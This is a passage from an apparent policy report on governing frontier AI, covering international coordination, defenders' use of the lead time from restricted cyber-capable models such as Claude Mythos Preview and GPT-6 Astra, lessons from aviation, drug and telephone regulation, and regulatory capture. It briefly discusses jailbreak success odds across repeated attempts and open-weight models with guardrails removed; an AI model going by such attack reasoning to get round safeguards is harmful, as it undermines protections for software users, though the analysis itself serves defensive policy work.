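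A few middle powers also control parts of the chip supply chain. The Netherlands has ASML, Taiwan has TSMC, and South Korea and Japan supply memory and equipment. These states could in principle demand a seat in any negotiation about chips. But Taiwan, South Korea and Japan rely on the United States for their security, and American export rules already reach many of their products, so they have more power to slow down an American plan than to impose their own.

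States that want to join a larger group have rival offers. China and 28 other countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026, with a stated focus on the Global South. In the same weeks, Görgen reports, OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed a US-led international forum that would set standards and give access to AI only to those who followed them. A country that needs American models may find it hard to refuse Altman's terms, even if it had no part in writing them.

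The best argument for starting with two states is speed, since a negotiation among 190 governments could take years. A limit on training would also achieve almost nothing without the United States or China. The Montreal Protocol began with a minority of the world's states too, but its members then offered latecomers money and more time. Middle powers could ask for similar terms now, including access to test results, a place in the warning channel and a vote on later changes. LaForge and Orr want middle powers to bring a common safety agenda to the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. More than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for an international AI agency.

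## Using the lead time before others catch up

Governments may need years to negotiate an international agreement, while open-weight models have recently caught up with closed ones in four to eight months. Whatever the outcome of negotiations, somebody has to prepare for dangerous capabilities becoming widely available, and they have only the lead time in which to do it.

### Six steps and who takes them

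The work has a natural order, because each step needs the results of the one before.

| Step | Who does it | What the developer must tell the state |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the capability | Developer, with government testers repeating key tests | Results from unfinished models with safeguards off, and the planned release date |
| Tell those who must know | Developer tells the government, which tells operators and allies | Which systems are at risk, how well the developer guards the model, and how soon rivals could match it |
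| Give defenders early access | Developer, with the government naming neglected sectors | Who has access, who asked and who got refused |
| Harden the systems | Software makers, volunteer maintainers, hospitals and utilities | Number of flaws reported and fixed, by sector and severity |
| Decide on wider release | Developer, or a regulator where the law allows | Tests of the safeguards, and which systems remain exposed |
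| Check whether the defence worked | Government and independent researchers | Attempts at misuse and any successful attacks |

The state shouldn't receive the technical details of every software flaw. An intelligence agency may prefer exploiting a flaw to having it fixed, and a central list of unrepaired flaws would be a target for spies. The developer can send the details to whoever maintains the software and tell the government only the number of flaws.

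A rough sum shows whether the defence will be ready. If maintainers hear of a flaw after N months, need F months to fix it, and users need I months to install the fix, the system stays exposed for

E = N + F + I − L

months, where L is the lead time. With N = 2, F = 0.5, I = 3 and L = 6, E is −0.5, so users are safe two weeks early. If an overworked maintainer takes four months instead of two weeks, attackers get three months. The developer could close that gap by keeping the capability scarce for three more months, and a government could close it by paying for another maintainer.

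### Adapting to a capability or withholding it

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, make the general case for defence. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of spread. Their framework includes measures to avoid harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. If hackers target hospitals, these could include prosecuting the hackers, repairing the software and keeping offline copies of patient records. They argue that controlling which AI systems exist becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones.

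In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the lead time an "adaptation buffer". She considers using these buffers more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to deny bad actors a capability permanently. As training gets cheaper, a permanent ban has to reach ever more people and computers. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute adds that nuclear non-proliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was only partly enforceable, even though bomb-makers depend on enriched uranium. Copying a model's weights requires no comparably scarce material.

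The case for lengthening the lead time is strongest where defenders are slow. A developer can lengthen it by guarding its weights against theft, selling access only to vetted customers, and not publishing the weights, since it can't take them back once they are public.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. Toner objects to permanent denial, but a government can agree and still want a nine-month lead instead of a six-month one. Guarding model weights is the easiest measure to defend because it does not restrict lawful users. Limits on publication burden those users more, and American limits would not apply to Moonshot or Z.ai.

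### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company withheld the model from the public but gave access to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair their software first.

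Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing the model, over ten times as many as it found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla's result is the best evidence that early access can work, because its own engineers could repair what they found.

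Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and which volunteers often maintain. It keeps a public dashboard of the results. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
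| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, maintainers patched one flaw for every six or seven new reports, so the backlog tripled. Anthropic had said in May that a severe flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

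Some of those reports were wrong, which makes the patching record look worse than it was. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them to maintainers without an outside check. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) says that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, analysed 34 of the 45 reports he received and found that 19 described no vulnerability. If half of the unchecked reports were false, the share of real flaws patched would rise to about 18 per cent. Many reports were also only weeks old. However, Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck could find only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, compared with 629 on the dashboard.

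In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) denies that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and objects that Anthropic withheld the details needed to judge. Garrity's count somewhat supports that objection. But Firefox still received 271 fixes, whether or not another model could have found the same flaws.

Anthropic had little lead time. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), it expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already made a similar jump in April. On 22 June OpenAI released a specialised version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to vetted defenders. It scored 85.6 per cent on the hacking test CyberGym, against 83.8 per cent for Anthropic's newer Claude Mythos 5, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*.

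Criminals had to wait longer because both companies restricted their strongest cyber models. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber capability in October, which would put the best of them, GLM-5.3, roughly where the closed frontier stood when Glasswing began. By October, GLM-5.3 had helped uncover more than 1,000 critical flaws in open-source projects, according to TechSpot (2026).

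The lead time was therefore about half a year, plus however long Anthropic had the model before April. Anthropic and its partners used that time very well for finding flaws. By the end of it, open-source maintainers had fixed somewhere between an eighth and a fifth of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. Outsiders can't calculate the share fixed in the partners' own products, because most partners haven't published their numbers.

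### The restricted functions of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-6 Astra, offering the general model widely but restricting its hacking ability. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 1 September 2026) rates Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, making it the first OpenAI model to reach that level. With the right tools, a model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

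OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, at least one of eight attempts would succeed about half the time. This is why OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to suspicious ones.

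Fortune (2026) reports that full access went first to a small group of testers that included the US government and organisations protecting critical infrastructure. Other approved defenders were to follow through Daybreak Blue, the lower of two access tiers. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that in a test of attacks on remote systems, Astra refused every task even with Daybreak Blue access, while the later GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 per cent. Defenders sometimes need a working attack to prove that a flaw is serious. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), some told TechCrunch that the limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

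GPT-6 Cyber is a version of Astra trained for security work. OpenAI opened it to selected customers on 5 November, 65 days after announcing Astra's rating. If open-weight models match Astra after four to eight months, most defenders will have spent a quarter to half of that lead time without the full capability.

OpenAI itself used the model on the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. In one run, it validated 948 flaws that could give an ordinary user complete control of a machine, and generated patches for them. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* puts the cost at $1.2 million, or less than $1,300 per flaw. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that the company sent maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches, but notes that independent verification is limited. Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) reports that ten days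 later the maintainers had fixed 61 and had patches waiting for another 43.

A fifth of the findings were fixed in ten days, which is much faster than Glasswing's record in open source. Proposed patches probably helped. The Linux kernel also has far more paid developers than most open-source projects, so a small project might not respond as quickly.

Human review now looks like the cheapest way to strengthen defence. If each of the 4,458 unpatched Glasswing reports took an engineer two days, clearing them all would take about 40 engineers one year. At $250,000 each, the engineers would cost $10 million, the same as the annual budget of the US government's AI testing body. Finding the engineers would be harder than finding the money, since a newcomer needs time to learn a project's code.

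### Who was left outside

Glasswing's first members were mostly large technology companies. Anthropic acknowledged that power, water, healthcare and communications were underrepresented, and in June it invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. The company thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need such tools, so at most one in a thousand had access.

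A small hospital benefits from Microsoft's repairs to Windows only if someone there installs the update. In IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026), Rich Mogull of the nonprofit Cloud Security Alliance expected a "flood of vulnerabilities and patches" for everyone. Early access doesn't help with software the hospital commissioned years ago from a company that no longer exists.

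OpenAI has tried to reach more defenders through security firms that use its restricted models on their clients' behalf, and OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits. But OpenAI declined to name Astra's first testers, so a government can't tell from public information which sectors or countries are missing. The chosen firms also gain an advantage over their competitors, which raises questions under competition law.

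### Why biology needs a different plan

A software company can repair a flaw before any attacker finds it and send the repair to millions of machines overnight. Protecting people against a new virus takes much longer. Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December. This was extraordinarily fast, but it still took longer than the recent lag between frontier models and open-weight ones. Manufacturers then needed many more months to supply the world.

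Early access is also less useful in biology than in software, where a model that finds a flaw gives the maintainer something specific to fix. Knowing about one dangerous virus that a model has designed helps defenders little, because countless others are possible, and the design itself is a hazard. The useful defences are general, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring wastewater for new diseases and stockpiling good masks. Governments have to start these long before a particular capability appears.

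If a programme of this kind takes two years and the lead time is six months, E is at least 18 months. Extending the lead time and keeping dangerous knowledge out of models whose weights developers intend to publish therefore matter much more in biology. Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* warns that once capable models run on local hardware, nobody can detect their misuse or enforce safeguards. DNA suppliers still offer a physical point of control over biological misuse, one that computer hackers don't need to pass.

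Even in software, a published fix can help attackers until users install it. In an Epoch AI experiment, GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks, which threaten users who have not yet updated. A government that counts the fixes finished, rather than the fixes installed, will overestimate how safe its hospitals are.

### Signs of waste and the danger of hasty rules

The clearest sign that the lead time is being wasted is a backlog of flaws that grows faster than the repairs, as it did in Glasswing. Officials should also worry if they learn of a capability from a press release, if approved defenders keep getting refusals, or if the access list contains only the developer's best customers. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* (2026) reports that Google found monthly disclosures of vulnerabilities more than doubled between the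 start of 2026 and October, with a similar rise in the number that attackers exploited. A successful search for flaws would increase disclosures, but the rise in exploitation suggests that many defenders are not fixing flaws quickly enough, though more attacks would probably have succeeded without the repairs. More hopefully, Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds, wrote in November that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true".

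Legislators who believe they have six months before others catch up may skip hearings and pass broad powers that remain in force for decades. They may also misjudge how long they have. When Anthropic forecast a window of 6 to 12 months, OpenAI was three weeks from releasing a comparable model to defenders. A rule from April 2026 that reserved Mythos-level hacking tools for licensed firms could, by the following year, deny honest researchers tools that criminals download for free.

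Waiting for complete evidence would also use up the lead time. A government can start with measures it won't regret if the threat proves exaggerated, such as paying maintainers and replacing old hospital software. Restrictions should expire on a fixed date, or earlier if testers find that a comparable model is openly available. The emergency suspensions in the FRONTIER Act partly follow this approach, because they would lapse unless renewed. But Congress would have to enact that power before the capability appeared, since it has already spent longer on the bill than Anthropic's lead over OpenAI lasted.

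## What aviation, pharmaceuticals and telecommunications show

Three industries that the United States has regulated for far longer than frontier AI offer a rough test of whether having few firms makes oversight effective. From 1934 to 1984, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) dealt mainly with one telephone company, AT&T. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) deals with two main makers of large passenger jets, Boeing and Europe's Airbus. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deals with hundreds of drug companies. If having few firms were enough, the FCC should have had the easiest job and the FDA the hardest.

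| | Aviation | Pharmaceuticals | Telecommunications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main firms | Two | Hundreds | One, with about four fifths of American telephones |
| What the regulator can withhold | Certificates that an aircraft needs to fly | Permission to test a drug on people and to sell it | Approval of prices and new lines |
| What it checks, and when | Design, factory and each finished aircraft, then defects in service | Trial results before sale, then side effects | Costs and prices, year after year |
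| Who pays | Taxpayers and passengers, while makers pay the staff who certify on the FAA's behalf | Applicants, for about two thirds of drug review, and taxpayers | Taxpayers, while subscribers covered AT&T's own costs |

### Aircraft makers that certify their own work

*Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021), a report written for Congress, describes three approvals the FAA must give: first for a new aircraft's design (type certification), then for the factory, and finally for every aircraft built there. Airlines have to report serious defects, and the FAA can order repairs or ground a whole fleet. Boeing can't sell an airline a jet that isn't allowed to fly, so the FAA has very strong leverage over it.

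Flying has become much safer under this system. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated that airlines worldwide had one passenger death for every 350,000 boardings in 1968–77, and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–22. That is a 39-fold improvement, even though the later period includes both crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. It's hard to credit this to the fall in the number of large manufacturers, because over the same decades engines became more reliable, pilots got better simulators and collision warnings, and investigators published the causes of accidents for everyone to learn from.

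The FAA has never done all the certification work itself. Its predecessors relied on private individuals as early as the 1920s. Under rules adopted in 2005, a manufacturer can run a unit of its own employees who inspect and approve aircraft on the FAA's behalf. When Elias wrote, the FAA's certification service had about 1,350 staff and $260 million a year to oversee some 1,600 manufacturers. The Seattle office that mainly oversaw Boeing had about 40 people.

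The FAA argues that delegation frees its own engineers to concentrate on whatever is new or critical to safety. But someone first has to recognise which parts those are, and Boeing's engineers knew far more about Boeing's designs than the FAA did.

### Two crashes of the 737 MAX

The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967. In 2012 Boeing applied to certify the MAX as another 737 variant and so avoided a completely new type certification. The MAX had larger engines, placed further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

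Boeing changed the design of the 737 MAX's MCAS in March 2016, and in September the FAA delegated certification of the flight control computer, including MCAS, to Boeing. Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that the FAA eventually delegated 87 per cent of the aircraft's certification. The agency approved the aircraft in March 2017.

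On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX's automated flight-control software, on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea and killed all 189 people on board. The FAA then estimated that the MAX would cause 2.68 deaths per million flight hours, about 27 times the agency's limit. It expected about 15 crashes over the life of the fleet without a software fix, but decided that new instructions for pilots would contain the risk until July 2019. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in much the same way, killing another 157 people. China and the European Union grounded the MAX before the FAA did.

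The FAA could legally have grounded the aircraft as soon as it finished its estimate in November 2018, so a lack of leverage can't explain the second crash. The agency relied too much on pilots to correct the fault, and it still understood the software poorly. According to Elias, officials did not see the full details of how MCAS worked until January 2019.

### What investigators found about delegation

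The Transportation Department's inspector general concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the process was inadequate. Its guidance didn't properly cover new technology in an old aircraft design, and Boeing's certification staff weren't independent enough.

The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* (2020), which Democratic staff wrote, describes two cases involving Boeing employees who represented the FAA. In 2013 one agreed not to emphasise MCAS as a "new function", because doing so might have meant more certification work and pilot training. In 2016 another raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated MCAS activation, both central to the two crashes, but did not tell the FAA.

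Four of these employees knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator. Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that any of the four employees told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who answered said they perceived "undue pressure".

Removing these employees would not have solved everything. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, and it accused the agency of regulatory capture. It acknowledged that some failures to pass on information broke no rule.

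Elias reports that a committee of experts appointed by the transportation secretary considered the FAA's delegation system appropriate and effective, and thought that a completely new type certification would not have made the MAX safer. The committee still wanted Boeing's certification staff to be fully independent when they acted for the FAA.

The evidence is stronger against how the FAA used delegation than against delegation itself. Forty officials could not have replaced Boeing's engineers, and an engineer inside the company did spot the critical problems. But that engineer's salary and career depended on the company whose aircraft was under review. The evaluators now embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI have outside employers, which should make it easier for them to report bad news.

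### The 2020 law and the door plug

Congress responded in December 2020 with the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act*. It authorised $27 million a year, about a tenth of the certification service's budget, for three years to recruit and keep technical staff. It also created a 24-member panel with access to unredacted records to review manufacturers' certification units, and confirmed that the FAA could limit, suspend or end a company's delegation. AVweb's *Congress Passes "Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act"* notes that the final law kept delegation, which some people had expected Congress to scrap or radically overhaul.

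Elias describes the main changes to everyday practice:

- The FAA has to approve each member of a manufacturer's certification unit, and supervisors may not interfere with the members' work.
- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about their designs, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.
- The FAA may not delegate system safety assessments until it has checked the assumptions about how people will react.
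- FAA employees can't earn bonuses for meeting certification deadlines.

The law also repealed provisions from 2018 directing the FAA to speed up certification and make full use of delegation. Congress had therefore called for more delegation two years before restricting it.

A later failure was in manufacturing. In January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX that Boeing had delivered about two months earlier. DOT OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) reports that the FAA had carried out more than 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers in three years, although its rules required only 54.

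But inspectors chose what to audit largely from their own experience, and they rarely visited outside the weekday first shift. Final assembly of the 737 and 787 involves more than 6,800 processes. If each of 300 audits had covered a different process, inspectors would have seen about one in 23. Boeing had data on where its workers had to redo parts of the 787, which would have helped inspectors choose, but the FAA had not asked for it.

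The number of firms is thus a poor guide to a regulator's workload. Two manufacturers can have thousands of processes to check, and five AI developers can run thousands of experiments. When there are few firms, a regulator can station inspectors at every one, but the inspectors still need records to decide where to look.

Concentration can also make a company hard to punish. The FAA settled two cases involving alleged pressure on Boeing's certification staff for $1.21 million, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. Grounding the MAX kept it out of service for 20 months and disrupted airlines around the world. A regulator may hesitate to act, even when it has the stronger legal position, if one penalty is too small to matter and another is too disruptive to use lightly.

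### Drug companies have to prove their case

The FDA got its power to stop sales after a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans in 1937. The following year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them, and in 1962 it also required them to prove that the drugs worked.

A company normally tests a drug in animals and then in three phases of human trials. Phase 1 tests for a safe dose in 20 to 100 people. Phase 2 tests for side effects and signs of benefit in up to several hundred, and phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in roughly 300 to 3,000. By the FDA's rough figures, 70 per cent of drugs pass the first phase, 33 per cent of those pass the second, and 25 to 30 per cent of the remainder pass the third. On these figures, six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter human trials pass all three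 phases.

The best-known success is keeping thalidomide off the American market. The sedative caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 babies, mostly in Europe. An American company applied to sell it in 1960, when the law made approval automatic after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept asking for better evidence until doctors abroad discovered the harm. The official American count was 17 affected babies, whose mothers had mostly received the drug as samples or abroad, though later researchers have found more. A 1962 law ended automatic approval, so a drug now stays off the market if the FDA is slow to decide.

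Requiring proof of safety before sale works less well for harms that are rare or slow to appear. If a drug causes a fatal reaction in one person in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 patients has a 74 per cent chance of including no cases (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰). If 20 million people then took the drug, about 2,000 of them would die from it.

The painkiller Vioxx exposed a different weakness, which was that the FDA had little power at the time to make a company run new studies of a drug already on sale. The FDA approved Vioxx in 1999, and a trial published the next year found more heart attacks among its users than among people taking an older painkiller. Its maker, Merck, suggested that the older drug protected the heart. The FDA changed the label in 2002, and Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004 after another trial confirmed the danger. The FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused between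 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. In 2007, Congress gave the FDA more power to require such studies after a drug's approval.

The FDA can review drugs from hundreds of firms before they are sold because a company that wants to sell a drug lawfully has to bring it the evidence. The agency doesn't need to find every laboratory with a promising molecule. In 2024 it approved 50 new drugs. Its workload depends on the number of applications, and it can raise its income as that number grows. Strong oversight before sale therefore doesn't require an industry to have few firms.

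### Fees, speed and the cost of a licence

Since 1992 drug companies have paid for much of their own regulation. A full application cost $4.3 million in fiscal year 2025, whether or not the FDA approved the drug. Three of these fees would exceed the annual budget of the US government's AI testing body. Every five years the FDA negotiates with industry over how quickly it will review applications, and Congress then renews the fees.

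Drug approval times roughly halved in the decade after 1992, from more than two years to a little over one, as the FDA hired more reviewers. The effect on safety is less clear. Congress's auditors found in 2002 that companies had withdrawn, for safety reasons, 3.1 per cent of the drugs approved in 1985–92 and 3.5 per cent of those approved in 1993–2000. With so few withdrawals, the difference could easily be chance.

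A 2008 study by Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs the FDA approved just before a review deadline were more likely to have later safety problems than drugs it approved at other times. The FDA disputed the data. If the finding is right, the harm comes from the deadlines that industry obtained in return for its fees, and a government could charge the fees without agreeing to deadlines.

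Relying on fees is riskier for a regulator when the industry is concentrated. If 500 companies pay equal shares, the regulator loses 0.2 per cent of its fee income when one stops applying. If five AI developers paid equal shares, it would lose 20 per cent. A government that wanted developers to fund their own supervision could reduce this risk with a compulsory levy on their revenue or computing power. The treasury would collect the levy and pay the regulator under a fixed multi-year budget.

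Licensing also affects how many firms there are. Olivier Wouters and colleagues estimated in 2020 that bringing a new drug to market cost a median of $985 million, including failed attempts and the cost of capital. Many small companies therefore discover a drug and sell it to a large one that can afford the last trials. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. Some of the missing drugs were probably ineffective ones that the law was meant to keep off the market, but the expense of trials still favoured companies with more money. A government that requires trials on this scale for AI may create some of the concentration that makes the industry easier to govern.

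### One telephone company and the state

The US government could quickly make bargains that affected a whole industry when it dealt with a single firm. In 1913, under threat of an antitrust case, AT&T vice-president Nathan Kingsbury promised in a letter that the company would connect independent telephone companies to its long-distance lines, stop buying competitors without permission, and sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union.

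Congress created the FCC in 1934 to regulate telephone service between states, while state commissions regulated local calls. They let AT&T cover its costs and earn a fair return on its investment:

allowed revenue = operating costs + (rate of return × capital invested).

With operating costs of $5 billion, capital of $20 billion and an allowed return of 8 per cent, AT&T could collect $6.6 billion from subscribers. Another $1 billion of equipment would let it collect $80 million more a year, plus the equipment's running costs. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in 1962 that a firm regulated this way has a reason to buy too much equipment if its allowed return exceeds its cost of capital. AT&T also bought most of its equipment from its own subsidiary, Western Electric, so regulators found it hard to tell whether the prices were fair.

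The state gained a reliable national network. The share of American households with a telephone rose from 37 per cent in 1940 to 93 per cent in 1980, partly because long-distance prices subsidised local service, although rising incomes surely contributed too. AT&T also ran Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory, for the government without taking a profit.

In return, AT&T got protection from competitors, sometimes to an absurd degree. AT&T banned customers from using the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece to keep people nearby from overhearing the call. The FCC upheld the ban in 1955, and a court overturned it the next year.

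In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric. The Defense Department, which relied on both, wanted them to stay together, and the 1956 settlement let AT&T keep Western Electric. But AT&T had to stay out of most unregulated businesses and license its nearly 8,000 existing patents, including patents on the transistor, free of charge.

Martin Watzinger and colleagues found in 2020 that inventions building on those patents increased by 17 per cent in the first five years, mainly because of young and small companies. There was no such increase in telephone equipment, where AT&T could still shut competitors out by buying from itself. Opening AT&T's technology therefore helped other industries much more than it helped the company's direct competitors.

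The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974. Two former heads of the FCC bureau responsible for AT&T testified that the commission had never been able to enforce the law effectively against the company. The two sides settled in 1982, and on 1 January 1984 AT&T gave up its local telephone companies, which became seven independent regional firms. AT&T's share of the long-distance market fell from about 90 per cent that year to roughly half by the mid-1990s.

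### What carries over to AI

The FCC had one firm to regulate and understood it worse than the other regulators understood their industries, while the drug regulator had hundreds of firms and the strongest control over what reached the market. Three industries are too few to prove a general rule, and it is harder to judge whether a telephone company's costs are reasonable than to see whether a patient died. But the AT&T case seriously weakens the claim that having few firms to regulate is enough to produce good supervision. Having only one firm to deal with helped the government reach an agreement with AT&T, but it did little to help the FCC check the company's accounts.

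The FDA's method is the most tempting to copy because it makes the developer prove its case, but it depends on tests that both sides accept. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* contrasts medicine, which has randomised trials, with AI, which still lacks a rigorous science of evaluation. If a law demanded proof of safety today, officials would have to decide what counts as proof with help from the developers, who know the models best, much as the FAA relied on Boeing. Governments could start by copying the parts that don't need an agreed test, such as compulsory disclosure, protection for employees who report problems, and the power to stop a release while officials ask questions.

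| Condition | Older industries | Frontier AI | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mature tests | Randomised drug trials; detailed standards for aircraft | No agreed test that shows a model is safe | Duties to disclose results and assumptions, but not yet a reliable pass mark |
| Slow product cycles | About five years to certify the 737 MAX; a target of ten months for most drug reviews | Anthropic went from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 in about five months | Continuous supervision of the firm, but not a ten-month review of every version |
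| Visible accidents | The world learns of a crash within hours, though drug injuries can go unnoticed for years | An attack can look like ordinary crime, and a developer can keep internal failures secret | Compulsory reporting and independent investigators with access to records |
| Physical products | Every aircraft needs its own certificate, and a regulator can ground the fleet | Anyone can copy published weights | Orders to withdraw closed models, but no recall of open-weight ones |
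| National jurisdiction | The FAA and its European counterpart generally accept each other's certificates, but each can ground an aircraft | American and Chinese regulators have no such arrangement | Shared standards among friendly states, with testers who can reach their own verdict |

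## Regulatory capture when the regulated firms are few

The congressional committee that investigated the Boeing 737 MAX accused the FAA of regulatory capture, and many critics expect an agency that supervises five or ten AI developers to be captured too. Such accusations are hard to prove. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) defines capture as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. By that definition, lobbying alone isn't capture, and neither is a harmful policy that industry didn't influence.

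### Why a few firms organise so easily

The economist George Stigler (1971) treated regulation as something that industries demand and politicians supply. A government can pay subsidies, keep out new competitors, hamper substitute products or let firms fix prices. A firm may earn more from such favours than from improving what it sells.

Stigler applied Mancur Olson's argument about small groups to producers and the public (ProMarket, 2021). Suppose a rule transfers $1 billion from the public to five firms. Each firm gains $200 million, and each of 100 million people loses $10. A lobbying campaign that raises the chance of the rule passing by one percentage point is worth $2 million to a single firm, even if the other four contribute nothing. Lowering the chance by the same amount is worth 10 cents to a citizen. With fifty firms, each would gain $20 million from the rule and only $200,000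 from the campaign, so most would probably wait for another firm to pay for it.

The example assumes that all five firms want the same rule, but AI developers often disagree. If two of the firms stand to lose from the rule, they have as much reason to fight it as the others have to support it.

Stigler concluded that, as a rule, an industry acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". A critic in ProMarket considers this overstated, and industries do sometimes lose. American carmakers resisted mandatory airbags for years before Congress required them.

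### Information, jobs and admiration

Officials who don't understand a frontier model have to ask people who do. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that the dominant companies supply much of this expertise and have a stake in the outcome. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that debating technical details with AI companies is like debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics. An official can ask a rival company for a second opinion, but five companies may all prefer to leave out the same facts.

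Regulators can also depend on the firms they oversee for future jobs. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. AI specialists in government have only a few potential employers at the frontier, so offending two of them could hurt their job prospects. Wei and colleagues describe how Cédric O, a former French official, joined Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from requirements in the EU's AI Act. In Washington, a top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer moved to Microsoft, which then became the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. Both companies had access to policymakers, but these cases don't establish what would have happened without the job moves.

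Officials can also adopt an industry's outlook without seeking material gain from it. They attend the same events as executives and may come to admire them. One interviewee thought politicians echoed executives' views because they wanted to be close to "the cool tech CEO".

When there are few firms, a government can also regulate them by private arrangement. Gregory Allen, a technology policy analyst, complained in July 2026 that even written federal AI policy resembled letters to one company instead of rules for everyone, according to the Greek financial newspaper Oikonomikos Tachydromos. The government had just used export controls to stop the release of Anthropic's Fable. Such a decision can be quick and justified, but it is harder for outsiders to check than a published rule, and other companies can't tell whether officials would treat them the same way.

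### What the interviews found

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. They spoke with current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four of the interviews were with people in Europe. They did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed the interviewees a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

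| Channel | Interviews | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Arguing that rules would make the United States lose an AI race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and lobbying through trade associations |
| Influence on academics | 10 | Funding research centres and supplying computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
| Status | 7 | Dismissing outside experts as out of date |
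| Influence on the media | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |

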